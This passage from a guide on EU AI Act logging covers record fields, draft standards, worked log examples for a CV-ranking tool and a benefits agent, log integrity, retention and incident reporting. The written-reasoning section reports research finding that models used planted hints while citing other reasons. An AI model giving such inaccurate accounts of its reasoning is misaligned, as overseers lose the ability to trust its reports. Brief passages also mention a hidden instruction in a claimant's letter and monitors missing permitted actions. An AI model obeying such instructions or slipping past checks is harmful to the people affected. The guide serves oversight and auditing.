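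The one kind of system with a list of minimum fields is remote biometric identification, which identifies people, typically at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other features with a database. Its logs must contain at least:

- the start and end date and time of each use;
- the reference database against which the system checked the input;
- the input data for which the search led to a match;
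- the identity of the people who verified the result.

An investigator would also want the software version, the degree of similarity that counted as a match, and the input data from searches that found nobody, but the list does not require them. If the police stop the wrong person, the log will show the image, the database and the officers who checked the match, but perhaps not how weak the match was. "Each use" can also cover a long period. CEN's *prEN 18229-1*, a draft European standard on logging, defines operational use as a continuous period in which the system is active and identifying people. A camera that scans a railway station from six in the morning until midnight would therefore log a single use.

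Article 13 also requires the instructions for use to describe, where relevant, the mechanisms that allow deployers to collect, store and interpret the logs properly. Interpretation takes the most work, because an HR officer who finds "status 3" next to a score cannot guess that the tool failed to read the applicant's employment dates and scored the CV anyway. The instructions should give the meaning, unit and usual range of values for each field, and list what the tool does not record.

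### Two draft standards

Two standards are due to provide the details. The international standard ISO/IEC 24970 covers the logging of AI systems in general, and the European standard EN 18229-1 will relate logging to the AI Act. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains that the international standard supplies the technical foundation, while a presumption of conformity depends on the European standard's mapping to the Act.

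Neither standard seems to be available in final form. In June 2026, Smith reported that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached the final-draft stage and that the European standard had reached the enquiry stage, when national members comment on a draft. In mid-November, the German standards body DIN's project page, *Artificial intelligence*, still listed the European version of ISO/IEC 24970 as a final draft. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* also lists it as a final draft, but the page is undated and may be out of date. The catalogue entry for CEN's draft gives a publication date of 30 May 2027.

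A published standard gives companies a legal advantage only once its reference appears in the Official Journal. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission has the reference published there after reviewing the standard against the Act. Digital Policy Alert lists EN 18286, the quality management standard, as adopted on 12 July 2026 and in force from 14 October. At the same pace, the logging standard would give a presumption of conformity from about the start of September 2027, three months before the deadline for Annex III systems, which is too little time for developers to redesign a log.

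The first edition of EN 18229-1 may also contain faults that reviewers have already pointed out. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that the standards bodies could skip the final vote on delayed AI standards after a positive enquiry. If they do this for EN 18229-1, comments from the enquiry would have to wait for the next version.

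The drafts are still the best available guide. CEN's draft defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct from the logs "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning". The account is sufficient if an authority or the provider can use it to verify that the system conformed to the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. Logs could meet this modest test by showing that version 1.0 of the CV-ranking tool ranked applicants for an advertised vacancy, even if nobody could tell why the tool gave one of them a low score.

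The same draft defines an event to include an expected change that does not happen. This is useful for human oversight, because a recruiter who never opens a CV leaves no trace in a log of clicks. The tool has to record that the vacancy closed with the CV unopened.

CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, the version of the international draft that went to a vote in November 2025, makes risk the main criterion for choosing which events to log. Its triggers for a log entry include software errors, unusual inputs, possible attacks, signs of bias or drift, and human interventions. An entry can consist of a time, a source, an event code, the data and a severity level. The provider must justify its choice of events in the technical documentation and specify how the system reacts if, for example, the log's memory overflows.

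VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrotechnical association, lists the information that the international draft requires. Much of it concerns technical errors: codes, messages, failed operations, retries, fallbacks and recovery. These fields help in investigating a crash, but they would not help detect a tool that marks people down for career breaks, because such a tool returns a valid score and no error code.

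For faults of that kind, aai-institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, offers a better starting point. In its approach, the provider first writes down the system's purpose and planned changes, identifies situations that could lead to a risk or a substantial modification, and decides how to recognise each one. The provider then asks the developers whether existing logs already cover the situation and whether a new event is worth adding, and only then chooses the log events. Some needs will still become apparent only in use, as the international draft acknowledges. In the earlier example, the need to log the employment dates that the tool extracts from a CV became apparent only after a complaint.

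### Fields that answer an investigator's questions

Another way to choose the fields is to imagine an investigator who arrives a year after a disputed decision and knows nothing about the tool.

| Question | What to record | What a careless log would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Which version ran? | Separate versions of the software, model, prompt and settings | An edited prompt under an unchanged "version 1.0" |
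| On what input? | The original file and the text that the tool extracted from it | A job that the tool lost when it converted the file |
| With what output? | The score, rank and reasons, and any errors or blocked actions | An attempt that failed and so had no visible effect |
| What did a person then do? | Who acted, when, what the screen displayed, and the decision | An approval by someone who could not see the problem |
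| What followed? | The letter, complaint, correction or appeal, under the same case number | Harm that came to light months later in another department |

The logs should also link the model's version number to the training run and data that produced it. The aai-institute guide recommends unique identifiers for both. Without this link, the investigator can establish that model 1.0.3 produced the score but not how it differed from model 1.0.2.

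Investigators can get the order of events wrong if they don't know which time zone each log uses. Suppose the tool logs a score at 08:06 in universal time and the mail server logs the rejection letter at 09:05 in Central European Time. The letter went out a minute before the score existed, but without the time zones it would seem to have gone out about an hour after. The international draft recommends providing a way to determine the time zone of every entry and keeping entries in the order of events.

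### A record from the CV-ranking tool

The following record concerns the applicant who complained about a career break.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case and time | Application A-20418 for vacancy V-311; 14 March 2028, 09:12:07, Central European Time |
| Versions | Software 1.0; model 1.0.3; prompt 12; settings 5 |
| Input | Location and digital fingerprint of the CV and the job advertisement; extracted text; employment dates, with a gap from May 2022 to June 2025 |
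| Output | Score 66; rank 161 of 640; reason given: limited recent experience |
| Checks | Not a scanned CV; no forbidden or blocked actions |
| Human action | Recruiter R-07 opened the list at 11:40 and shortlisted 128 people, the lowest with a score of 71; did not open this CV |
| What followed | Rejection sent on 21 March; complaint C-93 received on 4 April |

The digital fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file. It almost certainly changes if anyone alters the file, so the investigator can check that the stored CV is the one the tool read.

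The record has to include the number of applicants and the lowest score on the shortlist, because a score of 66 doesn't explain a rejection without them. With these figures the complaint looks serious. Filling in a career break adds eight points on average, which would have put this applicant above the lowest score on the shortlist. The effect on this applicant may differ from the average, but the company can test it by running the CV through model 1.0.3 again with the gap filled in, if it has kept the model.

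The entry on human action shows that the recruiter relied on the ranking alone for this applicant. Recording this also amounts to surveillance of an employee, and the CV is personal data, so data protection law limits who may see the record and for how long.

### A record from an agent that handles benefit claims

An agent needs a longer record because its answer may depend on dozens of earlier steps. Suppose a city uses one to prepare decisions on housing benefit. Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. The agent reads each claim, looks up the rules and the claimant's income, and drafts a decision for a case officer. Now suppose it wrongly drafts a refusal.

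| Time on 6 March 2028 | Event | What the log contains |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | Session starts | Claim number; versions of the model and the city's instructions; permissions: may read the rules and the income register and draft letters, may send a decision only after approval |
| 10:02:13 | Agent retrieves a document | Search terms; the table of income limits, 2027 edition; fingerprint of the text |
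| 10:02:20 | Agent calls a tool | Query to the income register; reply: €1,840 a month; the permission that allowed the query |
| 10:02:26 | Agent drafts a decision | Refusal, because income exceeds the limit of €1,800 |
| 10:02:27 | Agent asks for approval | The exact text on the officer's screen: "Income above limit. Refuse?" |
| 10:02:35 | Case officer approves | Officer C-12; no documents opened |
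| 10:02:36 | Agent sends the letter | Final text; confirmation from the mail system |
| 27 March | Claimant appeals | Appeal number; link to this session |

The limit for 2028 is €1,900, so the claimant was entitled to the benefit. An investigator can find the outdated table within minutes because the log records the edition of each document. If the log contained only "consulted the income limits", the city might blame the model and leave the old table in the search index, where the agent would find it again for the next claimant.

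The record of the approval matters just as much. The screen displayed neither the limit nor its year, so even a careful officer would have had to search for the mistake. This officer took eight seconds and opened nothing, which looks careless. The city should change the screen as well as speak to the officer.

The log should record the city's instructions, the officer's requests and the text of retrieved documents separately. A claimant's letter might contain a hidden instruction for the agent to approve the claim, and an investigator must be able to trace that instruction to the letter. The log should also record the permission that allowed each action. A log of only a checker's decisions can miss actions that standing permissions let through unchecked, as in the stress test of Anthropic's checker.

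If the agent passes part of the work to a second agent, both need the same session number, and each of the second agent's entries should refer to the step that started that agent. The international draft requires links between entries where they are necessary to manage risk, relevant to the intended purpose and technically feasible. All three conditions will usually hold for an agent that prepares decisions on people's income.

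### Full capture, sampling and capture on alarm

Storage is rarely a good reason to record less. Suppose a national agency runs 10,000 sessions a day with 50 steps each, and every step takes up 4 KB, roughly two pages of plain text:

10,000 × 50 × 4 KB = 2,000,000 KB = 2 GB a day

This comes to about 366 GB over six months, the Act's minimum period for keeping logs, and fits on an ordinary laptop's drive. With 40,000 applications a year and one 4 KB record for each, the CV-ranking tool's log grows by only 160 MB a year, not counting the CVs themselves.

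Agents commonly resend the whole conversation to the model at every step. If the log stores all of it each time, a session takes up 4 KB × (1 + 2 + … + 50), or 5.1 MB, instead of 200 KB. The agency would then need 51 GB a day and 9.3 TB for six months, mostly for copies of the same text. The agency should store only what is new at each step and keep one copy of each version of a document that the entries can refer to.

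Sampling saves space but loses the cases that matter most to individuals. If the agency records 1% of sessions, a claimant who appeals has a 99% chance of finding no record of their session. Sampling also slows the search for rare faults. At that rate, a fault that affects 20 sessions a day has only an 18% chance of appearing in one day's sample and a 76% chance of appearing in a week's. Sampling single steps instead of whole sessions is even worse, because a log that keeps 10% of steps has a one in 1,000 chance of capturing all of a three-step harmful sequence.

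Capture on alarm means that the system keeps a detailed record only after a monitor has detected something. An agency that relied on a checker like Anthropic's to start recording would therefore have no details of the actions that the checker missed. It would also have none for the housing claim, because nothing unusual happened until the appeal three weeks later. Even a correct alarm at step 40 comes too late to capture a mistake at step 3, unless the system temporarily keeps the earlier steps.

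The agency should therefore record every attempted action, and the full session whenever the outcome affects a person. It can sample technical measurements such as processor load, and use alarms to trigger more detailed logging. The international draft allows this mixture. It distinguishes continuous, event-driven, scheduled and conditional logging, and gives the example of recording more frequently during a cyberattack.

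Recording everything is of little use if the logging function fails without anyone noticing. The simplest check is to compare totals. If the employer's personnel system contains 40,000 scores and the tool's log contains 39,200, someone has to find the missing 800. For the benefits agent, the city could go further and block any action that the system cannot log, because an hour's delay does less harm than a refusal that nobody can reconstruct.

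### What the logs leave out

Even a complete log records the order of events without establishing what caused them. The agent refused the claim after retrieving the 2027 table, so the table is the obvious explanation, and the matching figures support it. The CV-ranking tool's log shows a career break and a low score, but it also contains hundreds of other facts about the applicant, any of which could have lowered the score. The company can find out which ones did only by changing one at a time and running the tool again.

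Much also happens outside the logging system. A manager may tell recruiters over lunch to ignore everyone below 70, or a recruiter may paste a CV into a separate chatbot for a second opinion. The benefits agent's log contains the reply from the income register, but not the employer's typing error that made the reply wrong. Customers may also be unable to see problems on a supplier's side. The infrastructure bugs that made Anthropic's Claude models worse in August 2025 would not have appeared in a customer's log as a new model version. The customer could at most have noticed worse results and when they started.

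To replay a disputed session exactly, investigators need the same model, which the supplier may have retired, and the same instructions, documents and settings. They also need the tool replies from the time, because the income register may give a different figure today. Even then, the replay may differ because a language model chooses its words partly at random. With that randomness switched off, small rounding differences between servers can still change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks.

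Repeated runs are more realistic and sometimes more informative. Suppose the city feeds the recorded inputs to the same model 100 times. If the model refuses the claim 97 times, the fault is systematic and has probably affected other claimants. If the model refuses it three times, the true refusal rate is probably between 1% and 8%, and the claimant was unlucky. The city must correct the decision either way, but in the second case a search for one faulty document may find nothing.

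### Written reasoning as a record

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text belongs in the log as model output, like the score, rather than as an explanation of the answer, because the model may have relied on a factor that the text does not mention.

Researchers commonly use planted hints to test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. They give the model the same question with and without a hint, such as a note that points to a particular answer, and select the cases in which the hint changed the answer. They then check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. Models have often used the hint but given other reasons for their answer. How often this happens depends on the model and the type of hint, so a company cannot assume that a rate measured on quiz questions applies to its own tool.

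The CV company can run a version of this test itself. It takes 500 CVs with a career break and makes a copy of each with only the break filled in. It first scores the original CVs several times to measure how much the scores vary by chance. Suppose filling in the break then changes the score by more than this chance variation in 150 pairs, but the written reasoning mentions the break in only 30 of them. The reasoning would have mentioned the break in 20% of the cases where it mattered, with a margin of error from about 14% to 27%. An investigator who searched the log for "career break" would miss four out of five affected applicants.

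Written reasoning is therefore much more useful for starting an investigation than for concluding one. If the benefits agent writes that it is applying the limits for 2027, an officer can correct the mistake at once. But if the text does not mention an applicant's age, that is only weak evidence that the agent did not use it. Some suppliers provide only a summary of the reasoning, written by another model, so the log should record whether it contains the original reasoning or a summary.

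The company also has to be careful how it acts on the results. The quickest way to get rid of reasons that mention career breaks is to forbid them in the prompt, but this might leave the scores unchanged, and it would remove the evidence from the only log field where the problem had sometimes been visible.

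## Keeping logs intact, lawful and long enough

The applicant with the career break complained on 4 April 2028, three weeks after the tool had scored the CV, so the employer still had the record. If the applicant had complained in October, the employer might already have deleted the record without breaking the AI Act. The record is also useful only if it has not been altered, and data protection law limits how long the employer may keep it.

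### Retention periods in the AI Act

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control, and Article 26(6) requires deployers to keep those under theirs. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the amended Act, shows that both articles require a retention period "appropriate to the intended purpose" and of at least six months, unless other EU or national law, in particular on data protection, provides otherwise. The Act does not specify when the six months begin. The natural reading is that each entry's period starts when the system writes it.

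Ready-made software may fall short of the six-month minimum. In *Show HN*, systima offers a logging library for Article 12 that enforces a minimum of 180 days, but six months are 181 to 184 days long.

It can be unclear who controls a log. If the CV-ranking tool runs on the company's servers, the employer may control only what it can export, and each party may assume the other is keeping the rest. The contract should specify who keeps each log and let the employer export its records before the contract ends.

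The provider must keep documents for longer than logs. Under Article 18, it must keep the technical documentation (including the monitoring plan), the quality management documents and the declaration of conformity for ten years after it places the system on the market. This requirement does not cover logs. Member states must also ensure that a bankrupt provider's documents remain available, but the Act has no such rule for logs, so the employer should have its own copy of the logs.

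Financial institutions subject to governance requirements under EU financial services law must keep the logs as part of the documentation that law requires, which can mean keeping them much longer. When the police use AI to identify people from recorded images, they must document each use in the police file, so some of the information may remain there after the log is deleted.

### When harm comes to light after deletion

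National law can set longer periods for related records. CNIL's *Les durées de conservation des données à caractère personnel* (2026), a table of retention periods from France's data protection authority, lists five years for rejected applicants' files, counted from the date the employer filled the post. This preserves evidence for discrimination claims. CNIL classes the period as mandatory and cites a Labour Code article that gives victims five years to bring a claim, counted from the day the discrimination came to light. Some claims may therefore arrive after the employer has deleted the file.

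A French employer that kept applications for five years and logs for six months could produce a candidate's CV in court but not the score the AI system gave it. If the employer still had the old model, it could run the CV through it again, but this would not show whether a recruiter had ever opened the file.

The gap also affects investigations of whole groups. Suppose the tool has marked down applicants for career breaks since January 2028 and the company discovers this in July 2029. By then the tool has scored about 60,000 applications, but with six months' retention, only the latest 20,000 remain in the logs. The logs could not show how the fault had affected the other 40,000.

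Some monitoring takes longer than six months. At 200 re-assessments a month, recruiters need more than ten months to confirm, at three standard errors, that the error rate for women is 4.7% rather than 3.5%. If the employer deleted scores after six months, it would lose the oldest ones before the test was complete.

A provider should keep logs for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system and treat six months only as the minimum. Six months may be enough for a system whose errors become obvious the same day. A hiring tool helps make decisions that people can challenge for years, so at least a reduced record of each decision should last that long.

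### Making changes visible

The people who can most easily access the logs work for the company or the employer, either of which may want to hide a fault. Article 12, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, does not specify how to protect logs. Article 15 requires systems to withstand outsiders who try, without authorisation, to change how a system is used, what it produces or how well it works, but this does not clearly cover an engineer who edits the company's own records.

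CNIL's *Délibération no 2021-122 du 14 octobre 2021* (2021), a non-binding recommendation on logging, is more specific. It advises organisations to keep logs apart from the main system, for example on separate equipment where the application can add entries but not overwrite them. Only people who strictly need access to the logs should have it. CNIL also recommends timestamping and signing logs as soon as the system creates them, and suggests an alert if an authorised account tries to change them. For the CV-ranking tool, this means the engineers who maintain the model should not also administer the log storage.

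These measures make tampering harder. A hash chain makes it visible. It calculates a short code for each record with a hash function H, as for a CV's digital fingerprint, but the code depends on both the record's content r and the previous code:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, rₙ)

Real systems commonly use a function called SHA-256. The example below uses a simpler rule, which multiplies the previous code by 37, adds the applicant's score and keeps the last three digits. The chain starts from 100.

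| Record | Score | Calculation | Code in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74 | 100 × 37 + 74 = 3,774 | 774 |
| 2 | 66 | 774 × 37 + 66 = 28,704 | 704 |
| 3 | 81 | 704 × 37 + 81 = 26,129 | 129 |

Suppose someone lowers the score in record 2 from 66 to 56 to make a rejection look more clear-cut. The calculation now gives 28,694, so the code should be 694, but the log still has 704. If the forger changes that code too, record 3 no longer matches its code, because 694 × 37 + 81 = 25,759 and its code should be 759 instead of 129. The forger has to replace every later code as well.

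With only 1,000 possible codes, a forger could easily find a different record with the same code. SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible codes, and there is no publicly known practical way to find such a match.

But a computer can recalculate an entire chain quickly. systima concedes that the library detects changes but cannot stop someone with access to the storage from rebuilding the whole chain. A chain with the codes 774, 694 and 759 is consistent. Deleting record 3 also leaves no trace, because records 1 and 2 are still consistent with each other.

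Keeping a copy of the latest code outside the company solves both problems. If the company emails the code 129 to the employer on the evening of the third record, the employer can detect the change if the chain later ends in 759 or 704. The employer can send its own codes in return, so neither party can rewrite its logs without the other noticing.

A trusted timestamp does the same using an independent service. The company sends the code to the service, which signs it together with the time. The service never sees the records, but its signature proves that the code existed by then. With daily timestamps, someone still has a few hours to alter that day's entries before the next timestamp.

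An auditor checking one record in a chain needs the codes of the others. A Merkle tree reduces the number of codes needed by combining them in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, until one code, the root, remains. In a log of four records, the company can prove that record 3 belongs to the log by disclosing only the code of record 4 and the joint code of records 1 and 2. For a year's 40,000 applications, 16 codes are enough. An applicant's lawyer could verify the client's record without receiving anyone else's. CrawlQ (2026), a vendor of such records, points out that no statute names Merkle trees.

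Developers can combine these methods, and the *EU AI Act Article 12 reference implementation* describes a system with Merkle trees, trusted timestamps and a separate hash chain for each customer. At 50 microseconds per event, the national agency with 500,000 agent steps a day would need only 25 seconds of computing time a day.

### What an intact chain leaves open

A hash chain protects whatever the system wrote, including mistakes. If a recruiter used a colleague's login, the chain preserves the wrong name. If the tool recorded a score of 66 but displayed 56 on the recruiter's screen, the record passes every integrity check, but an investigator reading it would think the recruiter saw 66.

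Systima considers missing records a bigger practical risk than edited ones. If the logging function fails for an hour, the next record links to the last one before the failure, and the chain shows no gap. Numbering entries consecutively would not help if the tool assigns each number only when it writes an entry. Comparing the log's totals with those in the personnel system would detect the loss, because that system does not depend on the logging function.

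The company could also run two versions of the tool and log only one. To detect this, an auditor needs outside evidence, such as rejection letters with no matching scores in the log.

### What data protection law allows

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies alongside the AI Act and requires a legal basis for any use of personal data. For the first six months, the employer can rely on its legal obligation under Article 26(6) of the AI Act. For longer storage, it might rely on another law, such as the French rule, or on its legitimate interest in defending itself against claims. It would have to weigh that interest against the applicants' interests. Public authorities cannot rely on legitimate interests when they perform their tasks, so the city with the benefits agent would need a basis in public law. An employer whose tool is exempt under the grace period has no duty to log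 under the AI Act, so it needs another legal basis from the first day.

The GDPR also requires data minimisation, which means collecting only the data needed for the purpose. CNIL recommends logging who did what and when, with a reference to the data concerned rather than a copy. CNIL wrote this advice for logs of people's access to files, so it applies directly to the recruiters' actions but only by analogy to the tool's scores. An investigator also needs the text that the tool extracted from the CV. The employer can satisfy both requirements by storing that text once, in a protected place, and logging only its location and fingerprint.

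The two laws conflict most over storage limitation, the rule against keeping personal data longer than necessary. CNIL considers six months to a year sufficient for most access logs. It accepts up to three years in common cases where an organisation can show a particular risk of misuse and has documented procedures for internal investigations. An organisation may keep logs longer to meet a legal obligation or for a specific purpose such as litigation, but it must document its reasons.

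CNIL also warns that logs can retain data that the main system has already deleted. If the main data are kept for less than six months, it recommends keeping only pseudonymous identifiers in the log or automatically purging expired data from it. This also suits the AI Act, since the employer could keep the record of events for the full six months without keeping the CV.

A CV may reveal a person's health, religion or trade union membership, for which the GDPR has stricter rules. The employer can keep such details if they are necessary for legal claims, but it should restrict access to the extracted text more tightly than access to the score. It should restrict access to free-text reasons just as tightly, because a tool that writes "gap due to cancer treatment" puts health data in a field many recruiters can read.

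Article 4a of the AI Act allows sensitive data such as ethnicity in bias tests only where strictly necessary. Mondaq's *EDPB, EDPS issue joint opinion on simplifying AI rule implementation* (2026) reports that the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor had asked the legislators to keep this condition. Article 4a takes its text from the old Article 10(5), under which an organisation must delete the data when it has corrected the bias or when the retention period ends, whichever comes first. The employer should therefore keep applicants' ethnicity in a separate file and never in the permanent log. After correcting the bias, it can keep totals as evidence that the bias existed.

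### Recruiters in the log

The log also shows which CVs a recruiter opened and how quickly they decided. CNIL recommends keeping logs of workers' activity for six months to one year when they are used to detect intrusions and audit security.

CNIL regards reuse for purposes other than security as a likely misuse of the data, which would include using the same figures for bonuses or warnings. The employer has good reason to study how recruiters use the tool, because it must ensure human oversight, but it should declare that purpose before collecting the data. It could report the results by team and look at an individual's record only after an alarm.

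Recruiters must know that logging takes place, what kind of data is collected and how long it is kept. CNIL suggests a notice on the login screen. Article 26(7) of the AI Act also requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system that the workers will be subject to. Recruiters who only operate the CV-ranking tool may fall outside this wording, but telling them and the works council takes little effort.

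### Requests for access and erasure

Applicants can ask for a copy of their personal data, including the tool's score and the reasons for it. The employer needs to be able to find this data by application number without opening other people's records. In *Pankki S* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that people can learn when and why someone consulted their data, but usually not which employee did, so the employer can normally leave out the recruiter's identity.

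Deleting logs too early can also conflict with this right. CNIL refers to the Court's 2009 *Rijkeboer* judgment, which concerned a Dutch city that kept residents' data for a long time but, after a year, deleted the record of who had received them. The Court found that this difference in storage periods did not strike a fair balance unless keeping the record longer would be an excessive burden. The case was about disclosures to others, but an employer that keeps a CV for five years and deletes the score after six months could face a similar argument.

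An applicant may also ask the employer to erase the data. Under the GDPR, the employer can refuse as far as it needs the data to meet a legal obligation or deal with legal claims. Once neither reason applies, the employer must erase the record, which can break a hash chain.

The solution is to build the chain from a code, or hash, of each record's content and store the content elsewhere. When the employer deletes the content, the code remains and the later links still work. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a log format for AI agents that hashes inputs and outputs and replaces a deleted record with a marker called a "tombstone". The proposal is an Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit, and has no official standing.

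The remaining code can itself be personal data. Anyone who suspects that a certain person applied could hash that person's email address and search the log for the result. A code made from a score alone is even easier to crack, because there are only 101 whole numbers from 0 to 100 to try. The tool should add a long random value to each record before hashing it, and the employer should delete that value together with the content.

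### The unfinished reform of the GDPR

The 2026 amendments to the AI Act did not change these GDPR rules, which still apply. A separate proposal, the Digital Omnibus, would change some of them. The member states agreed on their position on the proposal in October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations between the institutions can start only when the European Parliament also has a position (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

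The part most relevant to logs concerns pseudonymised data, such as scores recorded under an application number instead of a name. White reports that the European Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, so that information that could be used to identify someone would not necessarily count as personal. The member states rejected this. A background paper by the Council of the EU describes their alternative, a new Article 29a that would set out what makes a person identifiable and would have the European Data Protection Board issue an opinion on pseudonymisation. In June 2026, the Council added a paragraph on passing such data to others, which could affect an employer that sends pseudonymous logs to the company.

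Neither version would help a company that holds the full text of CVs, because a career history usually identifies a person even without a name. The outcome could matter for a company that holds only scores. Guidelines by the Commission and the Board on how the two laws fit together might also help. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* (2026) reported in June that the final guidelines could be ready by the end of the year.

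### Keeping more or keeping less

If logs are kept for a long time, both the applicant and the employer in a dispute can use them to prove whether a hiring tool penalised a career break. The company can also use them to find faults that develop slowly or occur rarely, and to investigate an attack it discovers years later.

The case for short retention is also strong. If an employer receives 40,000 applications a year, a thief who copies six months of logs gets data on about 20,000 people, compared with 200,000 for five years of logs. Each extra year also gives managers more opportunity to use the records for other purposes. Most of the records will never matter, although the employer cannot know in advance which ones will.

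I think the case for keeping a reduced record for several years is stronger for a hiring tool, because rejected applicants would otherwise have little chance of proving what happened. But this does not require giving every recruiter access to every CV. Université Toulouse Capitole (2023) keeps its computer logs for at most one year, and after three months may use them only in anonymised form or on an official request. It stores the older logs in a separate container. CNIL describes a similar arrangement for personnel data, in which only authorised people can consult the archive, occasionally and for a stated reason.

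Encryption can enforce the separation. The employer encrypts each application with a separate key and gives the keys to the legal department, so somebody who copies the archive cannot read it. When the retention period ends, the department destroys the key, which also makes any forgotten backup unreadable.

After an alarm or complaint, the employer should put the records concerned on hold so that they aren't automatically deleted. For workers' activity logs, CNIL advises extracting the data, documenting the extraction and storing the extracted data separately until the procedure is over. The hold has to cover more than the complainant's record, because an investigator can judge a score only by comparing it with others. But holding "all data about the tool" would mean storing data indefinitely after every complaint, so the employer should limit the hold to a specific vacancy, period and set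 of tool versions. A hold can't recover records that the employer deleted before the alarm.

### A retention schedule for the CV-ranking tool

The schedule below assumes that the employer recruits in France and controls the main log, while the company receives a copy without names. In other countries, the national period for discrimination claims should replace the five-year period. CNIL has not specifically ruled that an AI log belongs to the application file, but the file would be poor evidence without it. The three-month period for CVs comes from CNIL guidance, as reported by Data Legal Drive, a French compliance company. The other periods without a legal source are suggestions.

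| Record | Keeper | Everyday access | Restricted archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores, ranks, reasons, versions and human actions, under code numbers | Employer; company has a copy for 12 months | 12 months | Until five years after the employer fills the post |
| CVs, extracted text and the list linking application numbers to names | Employer | Three months after recruitment ends | Same date, encrypted |
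| List linking recruiters' codes to people | Employer | 12 months after each action | None, except under a hold |
| Ethnicity or disability data for bias tests | Employer, in a separate file | Until it has corrected the bias, and at most six months | None; only totals remain |
| Each version of the model, prompt and settings | Company | While in use | Until the last score from that version expires |
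| Daily closing codes and timestamps | Both | None needed | Until the last record they protect expires |
| Monthly totals for groups too large to identify anyone | Both | Ten years | None needed |
| Technical documentation and quality management documents | Company | Until at least January 2038 | None needed |
| Records under a hold | Employer's legal department | None | Until the case ends, with a review every six months |

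Suppose recruitment for vacancy V-311 ended on 31 March 2028, when the employer filled the last post. Without a complaint, application A-20418 would move to the archive at the end of June, and the score would follow in March 2029. That month, the employer would also delete the link between code R-07 and the recruiter. On 31 March 2033, the legal department would destroy the key. But the complaint of 4 April 2028 puts a hold on the records of all 640 applicants, so if the case is still in court in 2034, those records will still exist.

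## Reporting a serious incident involving a high-risk system

Under Article 73 of the AI Act, a provider whose high-risk system causes serious harm must report it to the authorities, in some cases within two days. The provider seldom knows exactly what went wrong by then, so its first report usually depends on the logs and on what the deployer has noticed. The European Commission's draft guidance of September 2025 adds most of the practical detail on the procedure but is not binding. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk report under Article 55 instead.

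### The four harms

Under Article 3(49), which the European Commission reproduces with the Act's other definitions, an incident or malfunctioning is serious if it "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four outcomes:

- (a) someone's death, or serious damage to someone's health;
- (b) a disruption of critical infrastructure, in its management or operation, that is both serious and irreversible;
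- (c) a breach of duties that exist under EU law to protect fundamental rights;
- (d) serious damage to property or the environment.

A near miss does not count as a serious incident. If a recruiter notices that a CV-ranking tool is about to reject every applicant over 60 and stops it, no applicant has been harmed, so Article 73 does not require a report. The provider must still correct the tool under Article 20.

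The Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* proposes a threshold for each harm. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Harm | Threshold in the draft | Probably below it |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Includes life-threatening illness, even temporary impairment of a body function, a hospital stay, or a mental illness that prevents significant daily activities | A bruise that needs no treatment |
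| Critical infrastructure | Serious if, for example, it threatens lives; irreversible if, for example, operators must rebuild plant or cannot restore essential records | A power cut that ends when operators restart the system |
| Fundamental rights | Significant interference with rights in the EU Charter, on a large scale | One applicant misjudged by chance |
| Property | The property can no longer serve its purpose, and the damage exceeds 5% of the purchase price | €5,000 of damage to a €200,000 machine that still works |
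| Environment | Depends on the area's earlier condition and on the extent, duration and reversibility of the damage | A small spill that leaves no trace |

The threshold for fundamental rights is the most doubtful. Point (c) of the definition contains neither "serious" nor "large scale". The Commission argues that the duty covers only serious incidents, and that without a filter, reports that need no action would flood the authorities. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) concludes that one-off or minor violations are not reportable under the draft. But a one-off violation can be grave, for example if a face-recognition system leads the police to jail the wrong man for a week. The Act's wording covers that case, although the draft apparently does not. A provider that does not report it relies on guidance that a court could disregard.

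### Harm through a human decision

A hiring tool rarely harms anyone by itself, because a recruiter makes the final decision. The word "indirectly" in the definition of a serious incident covers such cases. Under the *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, an incident counts as a cause if the harm would not have occurred in the same form without it. The examples include a doctor who misses a disease because an AI system classified the patient as low risk, and an employer that considers only the applicants a biased tool lets through.

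With good logs, a provider can apply this test to individual people. The applicant with the career break, for example, was five points short of the shortlist and would probably have made it without the penalty of about eight points. An applicant with a score of 50 would have missed the shortlist even without the penalty but still received an unfair assessment, so the company should count both applicants when it estimates how many people the fault affected.

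The draft excludes harm that results from wrong and unexpected use, or from unexpected errors by users. This exception should stay narrow. Experiments on automation bias show that a company should expect recruiters to sometimes trust a wrong score, so the exception should not cover that error. It could cover a recruiter who rejects someone by clicking on the wrong name, because that error has nothing to do with the ranking.

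The Act is less clear about how certain the provider has to be. It requires a report once a causal link is reasonably likely. The draft treats this as much the same as "more probable" than not, although a link with a 30% probability could also be called reasonably likely. A company that waits until the probability exceeds 50% may therefore report too late.

### The deadlines

Article 73 of the AI Act requires the provider to report a serious incident immediately after establishing a causal link between the system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one. It also sets maximum reporting periods, which run from the day the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident.

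| Event | Outer limit | If the clock starts on 6 March 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 8 March |
| Death of a person | 10 days | 16 March |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days | 21 March |

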